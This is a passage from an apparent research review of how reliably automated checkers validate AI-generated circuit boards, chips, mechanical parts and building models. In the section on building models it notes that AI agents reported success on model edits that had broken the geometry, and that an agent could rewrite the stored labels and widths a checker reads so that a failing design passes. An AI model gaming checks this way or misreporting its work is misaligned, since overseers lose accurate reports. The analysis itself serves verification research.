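The last layer uses graph matching, which treats the schematic as a graph, with components and nets as nodes and pins as the links between them, and searches it for a known pattern. One pattern is the half-bridge, in which two power transistors are connected in series between the supply and ground. The output comes from the point where they meet, which in the usual version joins the supply-side transistor's source pin to the ground-side transistor's drain pin.

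Suppose an AI system swaps the lower transistor's source and drain. A power transistor of this type contains a diode that conducts from source to drain, so the swap lets current flow from the output to ground. When the upper transistor switches on, a large current flows straight through both transistors. ERC typically treats source and drain as passive pins and accepts the swap. Graph matching rejects it because the pattern requires the lower transistor's drain at the output, where the design has its source.

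Each design also gets a score between 0 and 1, which depends on the most serious layer that fails and the number of errors in it:

**score = layer's base + (next base − layer's base) × (1 − errors / error limit)**

For the graph-matching layer, the base is 0.7, the next value is 1 and the error limit is 5. A design whose only error is in this layer scores 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94. A design with one broken power rule scores 0.475, because the base for the power-rule layer is 0.4. The score determines which earlier attempt the language model repairs next, and the model also receives a message naming the pins at fault. With these messages, 81.3% of attempts by the open model Gemma-4-31B passed, compared with about 60% when the messages gave only the category of the error.

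### How often the improved checker is wrong

Zou and colleagues compared their checker with a board designer who had more than ten years of experience and couldn't see its verdicts. They chose 150 designs that the checker had accepted and 150 that it had rejected.

| | Designer: right | Designer: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Checker accepted | 140 | 10 |
| Checker rejected | 4 | 146 |

Of the 156 wrong designs, the checker accepted 10, a false-accept rate of 6.4%. The paper's false-accept figure of 6.7% is the share of accepted designs that were wrong. The checker raised false alarms on 4 of the 144 correct designs, or 2.8%, and three of those came from the electrical rule check (ERC). The wrong designs the checker accepted tended to have subtle faults, such as a diode arrangement that works only at one switching frequency.

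These rates come from a sample with equal numbers of accepted and rejected designs. The checker accepts most of a strong model's designs, so it may miss about half of that model's mistakes even though it does very well on the balanced sample. Of 1,000 attempts by GPT-5.4, the checker would accept 940 and reject 60. If 6.7% of the accepted designs are wrong, as in the sample, the checker would accept 63 wrong designs. It would also reject about 58 wrong designs, which gives a false-accept rate of 63 out of 121, or 52%. The true rate for GPT-5.4 could be much lower, because the sample mixed designs from many models and its 10 errors are too few for a precise estimate.

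The extra layers reject some designs that ERC alone accepts. On easy tasks, 98.3% of designs passed ERC alone and 88.1% passed the full checker. On medium and hard tasks, 84.9% passed ERC alone and 72.4% passed the full checker. If the two figures describe the same designs, ERC accepted about 86% of the easy designs that the full checker rejected, and 45% of the harder ones. Zou and colleagues call the gap between the two pass rates ERC's false-accept rate. That term assumes that the full checker's rejections are right, and the designer's verdicts suggest that nearly all of them are.

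The 5.2-volt regulator would probably still pass the checks. The published rules cover which pins connect to which, not the values of the resistors between them, and the replacement regulator has the same connections as the old one. To catch the fault, a checker would need the reference voltage from the datasheet, the formula for the output and the microcontroller's voltage limit.

### A language model as the reviewer

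AllSpice's commercial review system, DRCY, which Dumont and colleagues describe, is designed to catch faults of this kind. It divides a schematic into groups of related components, such as a regulator with its resistors and capacitors, and finds the datasheet for each part. One language model summarizes the relevant pages, and another grades the summary out of ten, mainly on how well it covers the functions of the pins. If the grade is too low, the system tries another copy of the datasheet, up to five times in all. Language models acting as reviewers then compare every pin with the extracted facts and comment on the errors they find. Reviewing a ten-page schematic with 50 to 100 different components takes less than 20 minutes.

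A language model can do the regulator calculation without anyone having written a rule for it. But its answer can change from one run to the next, so several reviewers examine each group separately and another model combines their findings, keeping faults that more than one reviewer found and rechecking those that only one reported. This helps with random mistakes, but less with errors in the extracted datasheet, because all the reviewers receive the same extract. If it lists the old reference voltage of 0.8 volts, they may all calculate 3.3 volts and agree that the board is fine.

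Dumont and colleagues give no detection or false-alarm rate for DRCY, though they report that large companies use it. Their demonstration uses a board with deliberately inserted connection errors, which is well suited to measuring both rates. Until someone publishes them, nobody outside the company can tell whether DRCY finds most datasheet faults or only the obvious ones, or how many false alarms an engineer has to read for each real fault.

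Some engineers doubt that a language model should make the final decision. Electronic Design's *Can AI Really Review a Schematic?* (2026), contributed by the company E-Sharp, argues that generative models alone can't check a schematic. PCBSchemaGen uses a language model to extract rules for a chip, which people can correct once and reuse for every design with that chip. DRCY's language model can consider faults that no rule covers, but its reasoning needs checking each time.

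### Boards that someone built

Neither system examines the copper, so detecting poor signal integrity requires another kind of check. Quilter points out that a board can have every connection in place and pass DRC while its fast signals interfere with each other or lack a clean return path for their current. The company's layout system runs physics checks on many candidate layouts while generating them. The checks cover the ground layer under fast traces, the coupling between pairs of signal wires, the return path where a signal changes layers, and impedance, which must stay within a set range to prevent reflections. They cover much more than minimum widths and gaps, but Quilter gives no false-accept rate for them.

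Quilter's main evidence is Project Speedrun, an eight-layer computer motherboard that can run Linux. Quilter reports that its system placed the parts and routed the board, and that the first manufactured version needed no redesign. This is the company's own claim, but anyone can download and inspect the design files. Quilter's workflow also includes a short clean-up of the layout before manufacture. The project tests only layout because the system starts from a finished schematic, so a wrong regulator in the schematic would have ended up on the board however good the layout was.

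Zou and colleagues also show a manufactured board, a 5,000-watt power converter whose schematic came from PCBSchemaGen. Engineers did the layout and handled the manufacturing. The board shows that such a schematic can go through a normal engineering process, but not that the checker's verdicts are reliable.

Anthropic's *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026) makes the most ambitious claim. It reports that three prototypes, a speakerphone, a voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet, all worked without any fixes to their circuitry. Little more than a year earlier, the models Anthropic tested couldn't reliably lay out a circuit board. This is a company's report on its own product, but if it is accurate, the EDA Bench scores from May 2026 are a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

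A working prototype is stronger evidence than a clean ERC report, because the physical board responds to the real voltages, not the schematic's labels. Testing one would expose the 5.2-volt regulator within seconds. But three prototypes are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. Even if Claude designed only these three and all of them worked, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 37%. A prototype that works on a desk may also fail in the heat, with a weak battery or after a year of use, so a company that plans to make thousands of boards has to test for those conditions separately.

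## How do checkers for mechanical parts and buildings compare?

Mechanical engineers and architects also check their designs with software, and AI systems now produce designs in both fields. Some of these checks need only the design file, as lint and DRC do. But whether a bracket is strong enough depends on the weight it will carry, and whether a building has enough exits depends on how people will use its rooms. These facts are often missing from the design file or wrong.

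### What makes a shape a valid solid

Most computer-aided design (CAD) files describe a mechanical part by its boundary, which consists of faces, the edges where they meet, and the corners where the edges meet. The boundary forms a valid solid if it encloses a volume and doesn't pass through itself. A box without a lid fails because it isn't closed. Two cubes that touch along a single edge also fail, because four faces meet at that edge instead of two. Engineers call this a non-manifold connection, and no machine could make it, because the joint has no thickness.

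A second group of rules covers manufacture. *CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026), a benchmark for AI-generated parts, requires walls at least 1 mm thick, holes at least 2 mm wide, and holes no deeper than eight times their width. A chip factory's design rules describe its own process in detail, but these three limits are much rougher because a mill, a mould and a 3D printer each have different limits. Singh and colleagues don't treat meeting them as proof that a workshop could make the part.

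### A valid bracket that bends

Suppose a flat aluminium bracket sticks out 100 mm from a wall. It is 20 mm wide and 3 mm thick, and someone will hang 20 kg from its free end, which is a load of about 200 newtons (N). The bracket is a closed solid with thick enough walls, so it passes the checks on geometry and manufacture. The highest bending stress is at the wall:

**stress = 6FL / (bh²) = 6 × 200 × 100 / (20 × 3²) ≈ 667 MPa**

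Here *F* is the load in newtons, *L*, *b* and *h* are the length, width and thickness in millimetres, and the result is in megapascals (MPa). A common structural aluminium alloy, 6061-T6, starts to bend permanently at about 276 MPa, its yield strength, so this bracket would fail. Doubling the thickness to 6 mm cuts the stress to a quarter, about 167 MPa, so the bracket would hold.

Most parts have no such simple formula, so engineers use finite element analysis (FEA). The software divides the part into many small pieces, called elements, and treats each as a simple elastic body. It then finds how every element must move for all the forces to balance, and calculates the stress from those movements. The engineer has to specify the material, the load, and where the part is held.

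The result is reliable only if those inputs are correct. If someone enters the 20 kg as 20 N, the calculated stress in the 3 mm bracket drops to 67 MPa, and the check passes with a fourfold margin. The solver can't detect the mistake, because 20 N is a reasonable load for some other bracket. The right limit also depends on what the part is for. The tip of the 6 mm bracket sinks by about 2.7 mm under the full load, which is fine for a coat hook but perhaps not for a camera mount.

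### Valid solids that are the wrong part

Singh and colleagues measured how often AI-generated parts pass the geometry check but fail a stricter one. They asked eight models to write CAD programs for 300 parts, with one attempt each. Of the 2,400 programs, 1,030 produced a valid solid, and only 432 of those also met the stated requirements and the manufacturing limits. The geometry check accepted 598 of the 1,968 wrong designs, a false-accept rate of 30%. But 58% of the designs it accepted were wrong, compared with about 14% of the chip designs that synthesis accepted in the ResBench results. This comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ. The comparison also depends on the requirement checks being right, but they are based on one original part and could reject a different design that would work as well.

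The researchers then ran FEA on 164 of the parts, some of them at several sizes. They gave the AI-generated part and the original the same material, supports and loads. The solver failed in only 5 of 1,809 attempts. Another 573 failed earlier, because the software couldn't divide the part into elements or find the surfaces where the load and supports belonged. In 554 cases, the simulation finished but the part broke a limit or behaved differently from the original, so a completed simulation is weak evidence that a part is sound.

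In some of those 554 cases, the part may have been good. The comparison penalises a difference in either direction, so it can reject a part with half the original's stress as well as one with twice as much. Singh and colleagues also assigned the loads themselves rather than using real ones, because the source files don't record how anyone used the parts. The assigned loads are fair for comparing models, but passing under them doesn't show that a part would survive in service.

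Many CAD benchmarks measure only geometry. *CADBench* (2026) has 18,000 samples and scores models on how closely their shapes match the originals, how often the shapes are valid, and how long the programs are. The usual measure of shape overlap divides the volume the two shapes share by the volume they cover in total. Suppose the original is the 6 mm bracket and the AI version has a slot 1 mm wide and 4 mm deep across its top, next to the wall. The slot removes 80 of 12,000 cubic millimetres, so the overlap is 99.3%. But only 2 mm of metal remains where the stress is highest, and the formula gives a stress of about 1,500 MPa there. The slotted bracket is also a valid solid with walls above the 1 mm minimum. Developers use similar geometric scores to train CAD models.

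### What a newer model gets wrong

The models in CADEngBench, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the best available. Zou, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, tested GPT-6 Astra as an agent that could run software and revise its own work. It designed 12 parts and mechanisms from written descriptions. All 12 met every listed requirement, and 11 were valid solids. The slowest design took over three hours.

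Even so, some of the designs had gaps where parts should join, or drive components with nothing to hold them in place or pass on their motion. Nobody had listed these connections as requirements, presumably because an engineer would take them for granted. The validity check can't catch these faults, because two parts with a gap between them are both valid solids, and most working assemblies have gaps somewhere.

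Validity checks also miss overlaps between solids. When Astra rebuilt parts from images, every solid in all 21 runs was valid, but it sometimes produced several overlapping solids where the original had one. CAD software can detect such overlaps if someone runs that check. In another test, Astra worked from engineering drawings, and three of the eight cases involved several parts that had to fit together. One set fitted, one had parts that overlapped, and one couldn't be assembled because structures were missing and dimensions were wrong.

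A CAD model also has to still work when its dimensions change, because engineers adjust them throughout a project. Zou, Shen and colleagues had Astra rebuild 11 existing parts as editable models. Six were valid, and the researchers changed ten dimensions in each of those, one at a time. Of these 60 edits, 52 worked. In one failure, making a housing deeper added material that closed its holes. A check of only the original size would have accepted that model. Only 4 of the 11 models were valid and passed all ten edits.

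This resembles the pattern in chip design, where stronger models break fewer fixed rules and a larger share of their remaining errors are functional. The study covers only a few dozen cases, too few to give precise error rates. *MUSE* (2026), a benchmark for multi-part assemblies, warns that a correct structure and matching interfaces don't establish that a design can carry a load or is safe to use.

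### Simulators as judges

A simulator can test whether a design works if someone writes down what the design has to do. *Toward Engineering AGI*, by Guo, Li and colleagues, presents EngDesign, a benchmark that does this for 101 tasks in nine fields. For each task, a script runs a simulation or calculation on the AI system's design and compares the result with the task's requirements. A design passes only if it meets all of them. Each model tried every task three times.

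| Field | Tasks | Best pass rate of any model |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics | 10 | 69.0% |
| Structural design | 13 | 50.0% |
| Digital hardware | 17 | 47.2% |
| Mechanical systems | 7 | 28.6% |
| Analogue chips | 5 | 0% |
| All nine fields | 101 | 34.4% |

OpenAI's o3 had the best overall result. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the pass rates are a poor guide to what current models can do. The mechanical figure of 28.6% is also based on only seven tasks, with 6 successes in 21 attempts.

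EngDesign illustrates what a good functional check requires. Graduate students and researchers wrote each task with its own script and a reference design that passes. Other reviewers then tested whether the description was complete and the script worked, and faculty experts reviewed the tasks that passed. One DRC rule file works for every chip made in the same process, but a script that tests a bracket under 200 N is of little use for a pump. Like a testbench, such a script can also miss requirements its author forgot to include.

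### Which building rules a computer can check

Architects describe buildings in building information models (BIM). Unlike a plain drawing, the model records what each object is, so the entry for a door includes its type, width and perhaps fire rating. Most programs can exchange these models in a common format, Industry Foundation Classes (IFC). To check a design against a building code automatically, someone turns each clause into a rule, and software then finds the objects the rule covers, measures them and reports any violations.

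The difficulty starts with the clauses, because officials wrote them for people to read. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Text Classification-Based Approach for Evaluating and Enhancing the Machine Interpretability*, sorted clauses from Chinese building codes by what a computer would need to check them:

| Example of a clause | What the computer needs |
|---|---|
| Enclosure walls should be at least 2 m high | A height stored in the model |
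| Safety exits should be no more than 120 m apart | Positions in the model and a calculation |
| The steel should have the properties in a certain table | The table |
| Buildings should use natural ventilation | A definition of natural ventilation |
| Doors and windows should meet the requirements for use | Human judgement |

Zheng and colleagues gave a clause one point if it resembled the first two examples, half a point if it resembled the next two, and zero if it was too general. More than 150 Chinese codes scored 34.4% on average. This average understates how much of a design a computer could check, because definitions and maintenance instructions also score zero, even though they contain no requirements for the design. In earlier studies that Zheng and colleagues list, the share of clauses a computer can handle ranges from 14% to 47%, depending on the country, the type of document and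 the definition used.

The 47% comes from the most detailed of these studies, *Automated compliance checking in healthcare building design* (Soliman-Junior, Tzortzopoulos and colleagues, 2021), which examined about 3,800 requirements in five British documents. A limit of four beds in a shared room is easy to turn into a rule, but a requirement for a "safe and secure" children's play area is hard to automate because someone has to judge whether the area is safe. Other clauses are vague only because they are poorly worded, such as one that requires "adequate" sound insulation when it could have given a figure in decibels.

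Commercial software covers even less. In one of the five documents, 54% of the requirements could become logical rules, but the widely used program Solibri could check only 28%. In the design of a health centre, it correctly found that one treatment room and three consulting rooms were too small. But it also flagged doors along the corridors as inaccessible, apparently because it treated the doors as obstacles or couldn't handle the corridors' irregular shape. Soliman-Junior and colleagues had to guess at the cause because the program doesn't show how it reaches its results, and they warn that it could also accept a faulty design without explanation.

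Better wording would fix only part of this. According to *Unpacking Ambiguity in Building Requirements to Support Automated Compliance Checking*, regulators leave some clauses ambiguous on purpose. New Zealand's code, for example, specifies how a building must perform but not how to achieve it. Separate documents give detailed solutions, and officials must accept a design that follows them (Dimyadi et al., 2020, *Computerising the NZ Building Code*). A computer can check many of those details, but a checker based on them will raise a false alarm if an architect meets the performance requirement another way.

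### When the building model is wrong

A clear rule can still give the wrong answer if the building model is wrong. *ARCHER* (Anand, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a parking bay that must be at least 2.4 m wide and 4.8 m long. Suppose someone redraws a 2.4 m wide bay at 2.2 m without updating its stored width. A checker that reads the stored width accepts the bay, while one that measures the drawn shape rejects it. However, one way of measuring, which draws the smallest possible rectangle around the bay, makes a slanted bay look wider than it is. If a column stands inside the bay, none of the four methods compared in the paper gives the right clear width.

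Missing context can also change which limit applies. *Automating Geometry-Intensive Compliance Checking in BIM* (Xiao, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes how a fire code sets the number and width of exit doors. The checker has to find the building's use, look up how much floor area the code allows per person, calculate how many people the rooms can hold, and then look up the exits they need. Suppose the code allows 10 square metres per person in an office and 2 in a restaurant. A 300-square-metre room then counts as holding 30 people if it is labelled "office" and 150 if it is labelled "restaurant". A restaurant mislabelled as an office can therefore pass with too few exits, even if the software measures every door correctly.

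Such errors are common in practice. *IFC models for (semi)automating common planning checks for building permits* (2020) describes a project that started with the models available rather than ideal ones, and found basic problems that often prevent automatic checking. AI systems can add new errors. In *BIM-Edit* (2026), which tests AI agents on changes to building models, small errors in the links between objects could ruin the geometry even when the agent reported success. An AI agent that edits the model may also write the labels and stored widths that the checker reads, so it can turn a failure into a pass without changing the building.

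### How accurate the newer building checkers are

Language models make it easier to turn building-code clauses into rules, but they don't interpret the clauses reliably. *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation* (2026) tested 12 models on Hong Kong's fire safety code. The proprietary models answered 80–90% of multiple-choice questions correctly. When the models had to write answers, experts rated the accuracy at only about 50–70%.

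Xiao and colleagues let language models do the checking themselves, with tools that look up clauses and measure the building model. Their system scored 84.3% on 679 fire-safety questions, with partly correct answers counted as half. Most of these questions asked what the code requires or what the building model contains. On the 137 that asked whether a design complies, 75.2% of the answers were correct, 10.9% partly correct and 13.9% wrong. The score doesn't separate false accepts from false alarms, a distinction that matters a great deal for fire exits.

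ARCHER, developed by researchers at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, uses language models only to write the checker. An expert first sets out the rule as a series of decisions and labels the correct verdicts in an example building. The language models then write a Python program, run it on the example, and revise it for up to 30 rounds. The finished program is ordinary code, so it gives the same verdict each time and an engineer can read it.

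The programs can also leave a check undecided instead of forcing a guess between "pass" and "fail". For a parking bay, they return an alert if the model has an unrecognised type or an invalid floor name, and flag the bay for a manual check if a side measures 10 m or more, since a bay that large is probably a modelling mistake.

Anand and colleagues measure accuracy by dividing the number of objects that the program and the expert label the same way by the number that either of them labels. A program that correctly labels three of an expert's four bays and misses the fourth scores 75%. On new building models for ten rules, programs written with GPT-5.5 scored 97.6%, and those written with the open model DeepSeek-v4-flash scored 95.4%. GPT-5.5 cost about $4.59 per rule, not counting the experts' time. When the language models were given neither the example building nor its labels, the average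 score across four models was 46.8%.

The 97.6% figure is probably somewhat too high. Anand and colleagues report the best-scoring version of each program, and if they chose it by its score on the new models, those models were no longer a fully independent test. The ten rules were also all ones that experts could write out as decisions. There is no comparable figure for the parts of a code that need judgement.

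### Rules, context and real tests

The table compares the four fields. The costs for chips and boards are the ones that Zhang and colleagues and Dumont and colleagues give.

| Field | What fixed rules cover | What someone has to supply | Real-world test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Detailed factory limits, and whether the layout matches the schematic | Specification, clocks and timing exceptions | About three months and over $10,000 per square millimetre |
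| Circuit boards | Copper spacing and allowed pin connections | Datasheet facts, such as voltages | Weeks or months, and often tens of thousands of dollars, for each new manufacturing run |
| Mechanical parts | Valid solids and rough manufacturing limits | Loads, supports, material and neighbouring parts | One sample and a weight for a simple bracket, far more for an aircraft part |
| Buildings | Clauses with measurable terms, often less than half of a code | Room uses, accurate model data and judgement | Laboratory or on-site tests of components, but no trial version of the whole building |

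Chips have the strongest checkers of the four. Their function is digital, so engineers can specify much of it exactly and prove that a design meets the specification. Engineers can't prove this for a bracket, because its behaviour depends on physical loads that someone has to estimate.

Building checkers have an advantage over DRC and geometric validity checks because many building-code clauses directly require what the public wants, such as enough exits for the people inside. A correct pass is therefore evidence about whether the building suits its purpose, as well as about its form. But that evidence covers only the clauses that were turned into rules. Experts have to judge the rest from the design, because they can't build a trial version of a building such as a hospital first.

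For a simple mechanical part, a physical test can make up for a weak checker. Once someone has made a sample bracket, hanging 20 kg from it takes minutes, and the 3 mm version would bend regardless of the load the engineer had typed into the software.

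## Can AI write the checks as well as the design?

Much of the work of verifying a chip is writing testbenches, assertions and rule scripts, and engineers already use AI for some of it. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of 604 respondents reported using AI in verification beyond pilot projects, though only 9.0% called it broadly integrated. Siemens EDA lists test generation, debugging and coverage analysis among the leading uses.

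An AI-written check can be wrong in the same way as the design. If a model misreads the specification and writes both the design and the check from that misreading, the design passes the check despite the error.

### One misreading in two files

Suppose an image-processing chip needs a block that adds two brightness values. The specification reads: "Inputs are unsigned 8-bit values. On overflow, the result is limited to 8 bits." Eight bits can hold at most 255, so the sentence has two possible meanings. Either any larger sum becomes 255, which engineers call saturation, or the circuit keeps only the lowest eight bits, so that 256 becomes 0 and counting starts again. The customer wants saturation, but the model assumes the second meaning and writes this line, in which `y` is 8 bits wide:

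```verilog
assign y = a + b;
```

The same model then writes the testbench, which calculates each expected value in Python:

```python
expected = (a + b) % 256
```

For 200 + 100, the circuit outputs 44, and the testbench's expected value is also 44. The customer wanted 255, so a pixel that should be bright comes out dark. The circuit is wrong for every input pair that overflows, which is 32,640 of the 65,536 possible pairs. Even if this testbench tried all 65,536 pairs, it would still pass the circuit.

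That testbench would also reach full coverage and a 100% mutation score, and it would even reject a mutant that happened to saturate the way the customer wanted. A formal tool would prove the circuit equivalent to the Python formula.

A test helps less the more often the design and its testbench share an error. Suppose a model picks the wrong meaning 30% of the time. If it chooses independently for the design and the testbench, both will be wrong in 9% of cases and both right in 49%. The test will reject the other 42%, and about 16% of the accepted designs will be wrong. If the testbench always repeats the design's choice, every design will pass and 30% of them will be wrong, the same as with no test.

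### How models come to share an error

Different models can make the same mistake. *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* describes a pulse detector that should output 1 in the last cycle of every pulse. The specification includes a sample in which the input 01010 produces 00101. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.6, from different developers, both wrote circuits that output 1 after that cycle instead. A testbench written by either model with the same timing error would have accepted the other's faulty circuit.

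A model that can see the design may copy the design's errors into the check. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements* (2026) tested models that wrote formal specifications for both correct and faulty C programs. Only about a quarter of the faulty programs got a specification that was both valid code and consistent with the original requirements. As a result, a proof tool sometimes accepted a faulty program, though it rejected them far more often. The faulty code misled the models more often than they wrote specifications that were merely too weak. This evidence comes from software, but the same could easily happen when a model writes assertions from RTL.

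Sometimes only the check is wrong. In *VHDLSuite*, Shen, Shao and colleagues (2026) had language models translate Verilog designs and their testbenches into VHDL, another hardware language. The first translation of one design, a 64-bit shift register, was correct, but its testbench checked the output at the wrong moments and contained a wrong expected value. The system needed four rounds to get a pass, and every real fix was to the testbench. A system that assumed the testbench was correct and kept editing the register could have broken a working design.

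### Accepting good hardware and rejecting bad hardware

A useful check has to accept correct designs and reject faulty ones. In *DVBench*, Qian, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI-written checks do both, using 95 tasks that range from simple logic to parts of large processors. An AI agent gets a specification and a list of the design's inputs and outputs, and has to build a complete test environment in UVM (Universal Verification Methodology), the standard industry framework. The environment includes a reference model, which is software that predicts what the hardware should output.

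The researchers then ran each environment on the correct design and on ten faulty versions. Experts had reviewed every fault to make sure that it violated the specification and that allowed inputs could expose it. To succeed overall, an environment also had to reach 90% on four kinds of coverage, and its reference model had to match the correct design exactly on a hidden set of inputs.

| Model and agent software | Compiles | Accepts the correct design | Faults detected, on average | Detects all ten faults | Overall success |
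|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 100% | 94.7% | 85.8% | 55.8% | 21.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, Codex | 100% | 94.7% | 85.7% | 52.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 98.9% | 93.7% | 80.6% | 43.2% | 16.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Claude Code | 100% | 96.8% | 83.5% | 46.3% | 14.7% |
| GLM 5.3, Claude Code | 71.6% | 41.1% | 32.0% | 8.4% | 4.2% |

The first two columns are weak evidence of how well an environment detects faults, since an environment that accepted everything would score 100% on both. The best agent's environments missed 14% of the faults on average, and on 42 of the 95 tasks they missed at least one. That is still respectable compared with the CVDP testbenches in the ChipArc audit, which missed 26% of their mutants, although those were different faults in different designs. The overall success rate is much lower mainly because of the coverage requirement, which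 only 35 of the best agent's environments met.

The agents could run their environments on the correct design while they worked, although they couldn't see its code. An agent that had misread an overflow rule could notice the mismatch and correct its reference model. On a real project, engineers usually have only the design under test, which may contain the same misreading. *DVBench* therefore probably understates the problem of shared errors.

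Even with this help, 26 of the 90 environments that accepted the correct design had an inexact reference model. Qian and colleagues explain that an agent develops its test inputs and reference model together, so both can leave out the same behaviour. The tests then never reach the cases where the model is wrong. In one task, the environment detected all ten faults although its reference model handled idle memory writes incorrectly.

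The researchers also examined 50 failures from an earlier round with GPT-6 Astra. They attributed 70% to insufficient testing, 26% to faulty reference models and 4% to simulations that ran too long. One network filter was supposed to accept only packets with the type code 0x0800. The tests included several wrong codes, but none that differed only in the last bit, such as 0x0801. A faulty filter that ignored the last bit therefore passed.

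### When an assertion and the design disagree

Human-written test environments also have gaps. *Verify the Verifier* examined four blocks of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip with a mature set of tests. One block generates pulses. If a pulse has the wrong period, its testbench ignores that pulse and reports no error, so the tests can't catch a bug in the timing of the pulses.

The researchers inserted 564 bugs into the four blocks, and 241 of them passed every test. After removing duplicates, harmless changes, bugs that the tests never triggered and some that the tools couldn't handle, they had 68 left. Claude Opus 5.5 then read the specification and a record of every signal during the passing tests, and listed behaviour that seemed to contradict the specification. It did not see the RTL at this stage, because code that contains a bug can make the bug look intended. In a second step,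 the model turned its findings into assertions. It could look up signal names and conditions in parts of the RTL, but it had to take the required behaviour from the specification.

A formal tool checked 167 of these assertions. An assertion qualified if it failed on the buggy design, held on the original, and was not vacuous.

| Result | Assertions |
|---|---|
| Qualified | 71 |
| Failed on the original design too | 86 |
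| Undecided, vacuous, or true of both designs | 10 |

The 71 qualified assertions confirmed 41 of the 68 bugs. When the model had only the specification and the signal declarations, its assertions confirmed 11 bugs, so most of the benefit came from the record of the design's behavior.

Many of the 86 failed assertions matched the documentation, so the failure count overstates the error rate. For example, according to the documentation for OpenTitan's pattern generator, disabling a channel returns its outputs to their inactive levels, but in the RTL the channel continues until it finishes its pattern. This one contradiction explains all 31 failed assertions for that block. In another block, most of the failed assertions were wrong because they set tighter time limits than the design needed. The researchers also ran the first step on the four original designs, and all nine anomalies it reported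 were real contradictions between the documentation and the RTL.

An assertion written from the specification can reveal that it disagrees with the design, but it can't show which of the two is wrong. In the study, the researchers could compare the buggy design with the original. A company developing a new chip has no original, so an engineer has to judge each failed assertion. That takes time, but it lets the engineer catch and correct a misreading of the specification. Assertions written from the RTL would have failed less often and hidden the contradictions between the design and the specification.

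### Turning layout rules into scripts

Chip factories publish their layout rules in prose, and engineers turn them into DRC scripts for each new manufacturing process. A mistake in a script can do more damage than a mistake in one design, because the same script may check every chip designed for that process.

Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 1,000 such rules in *Rule2DRC*. They ran each AI-written script on a set of hidden layouts, 13,921 in all, and counted it as correct only if its verdict matched a reference script's on every layout in the set. Many layouts were borderline cases. For a minimum gap of 5 micrometres, the set might include gaps of 4.999, 5.000 and 5.001.

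One rule requires a certain transistor region to stay at least 0.55 micrometres from another region and never overlap it. The reference script uses one line to measure the gap and another to find overlaps. A script with only the first line could accept a region that lies entirely inside the other, because there would be no gap to measure.

The best model tested, the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, wrote a correct script for 32.5% of the rules on its first attempt. The researchers then had it write 20 scripts per rule and generate test layouts on which those scripts disagreed. The success rate rose to 63.8% when the model chose a script after seeing the test results, compared with 37.6% when it chose by reading the scripts without running them.

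| GPT-OSS-120B | First attempt | Best of 20, chosen with tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 32.5% | 63.8% |
| Stops with an error | 48.5% | 4.1% |
| Runs but gives a wrong verdict | 19.0% | 32.1% |

The last row is 100% minus the other two. A script that runs but gives wrong verdicts is more dangerous than one that stops with an error, because the error is obvious to everyone. The selection process made scripts that run but give wrong verdicts more common overall. Among the scripts that ran, the share with a wrong verdict barely changed, from 37% to 33%.

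The model also had to predict whether each of its test layouts broke the rule, and 15.7% of these predictions were wrong. The weakest model, Qwen3-30B, got 37.6% wrong. Kim and colleagues found that the predictions still helped a little, but using them alone to choose the winner gave worse results. All three models they tested were fairly small and open-weight, so the best current models would probably do better.

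### Wrong designs that passed generated tests

The most useful figure for a reviewer is the share of designs that pass AI-written tests but are still wrong. *AutoVeriFix* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2025) measured this share with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now very old. One language model wrote a Python reference model and test inputs from the specification, another wrote the Verilog, and the system repaired the Verilog until it matched the Python. The paper describes the two language models as different but reports results under one model name at a time, so they may have been separate sessions of the same model.

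With GPT-4, fewer than 9% of the designs that passed the generated tests were wrong, and with GPT-3.5, fewer than 12%. The system measured which lines of the Python model the tests had run and requested more inputs if coverage was below 85%. Without this step, the share of wrong designs among those that passed was 22–29% for GPT-4 and about 30% for GPT-3.5.

The extra inputs cut GPT-4's share of wrong designs on RTLLM v2.0 from 28.4% to 7.6% without changing how the Python model calculated its expected values. Most of the accepted errors had therefore come from too few test inputs rather than a shared misreading. Faulty Python models may explain much of what remained, since 6% of them were wrong on that benchmark.

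The true shares are probably higher, because Tan and colleagues used the benchmarks' own testbenches to decide which designs were right, and Bhadra's audit showed that the RTLLM v2.0 testbenches miss many faults. Benchmark tasks also tend to be short and self-contained, while a long specification for a new chip leaves more room for misreading.

### Can independent checks break the shared error?

A common answer is to have a different model write the tests. This helps, but less than it would if models erred independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer and between models that were individually more accurate. As models improve, a second model may therefore catch a smaller share of the first one's remaining mistakes.

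In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write 48 versions of a program from one specification, then ran them all on a million random inputs. A single version failed on 387 inputs on average. When three versions decided by majority vote, the average fell to 131, and many of the three-version combinations never failed.

That reduction of two thirds is useful. But if the versions had failed independently, a majority of three would have failed on average less than once in the million inputs, because two versions would rarely be wrong on the same input. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to especially hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, so adding more models helps least with the kind of error in the brightness example. The result also comes from software, and voting between programs is only roughly comparable to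 testing one program with another.

A held-out reference design provides expected values that the AI system didn't write, so it can expose a misreading shared by the design and its checks. But most new designs have no reference, and a reference can contain errors. *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* describes a divider that failed the official RTLLM testbench because the testbench required a signal that the specification never mentioned. The same divider passed tests that the system had generated from the specification, and the disagreement led the researchers to the defect in the testbench.

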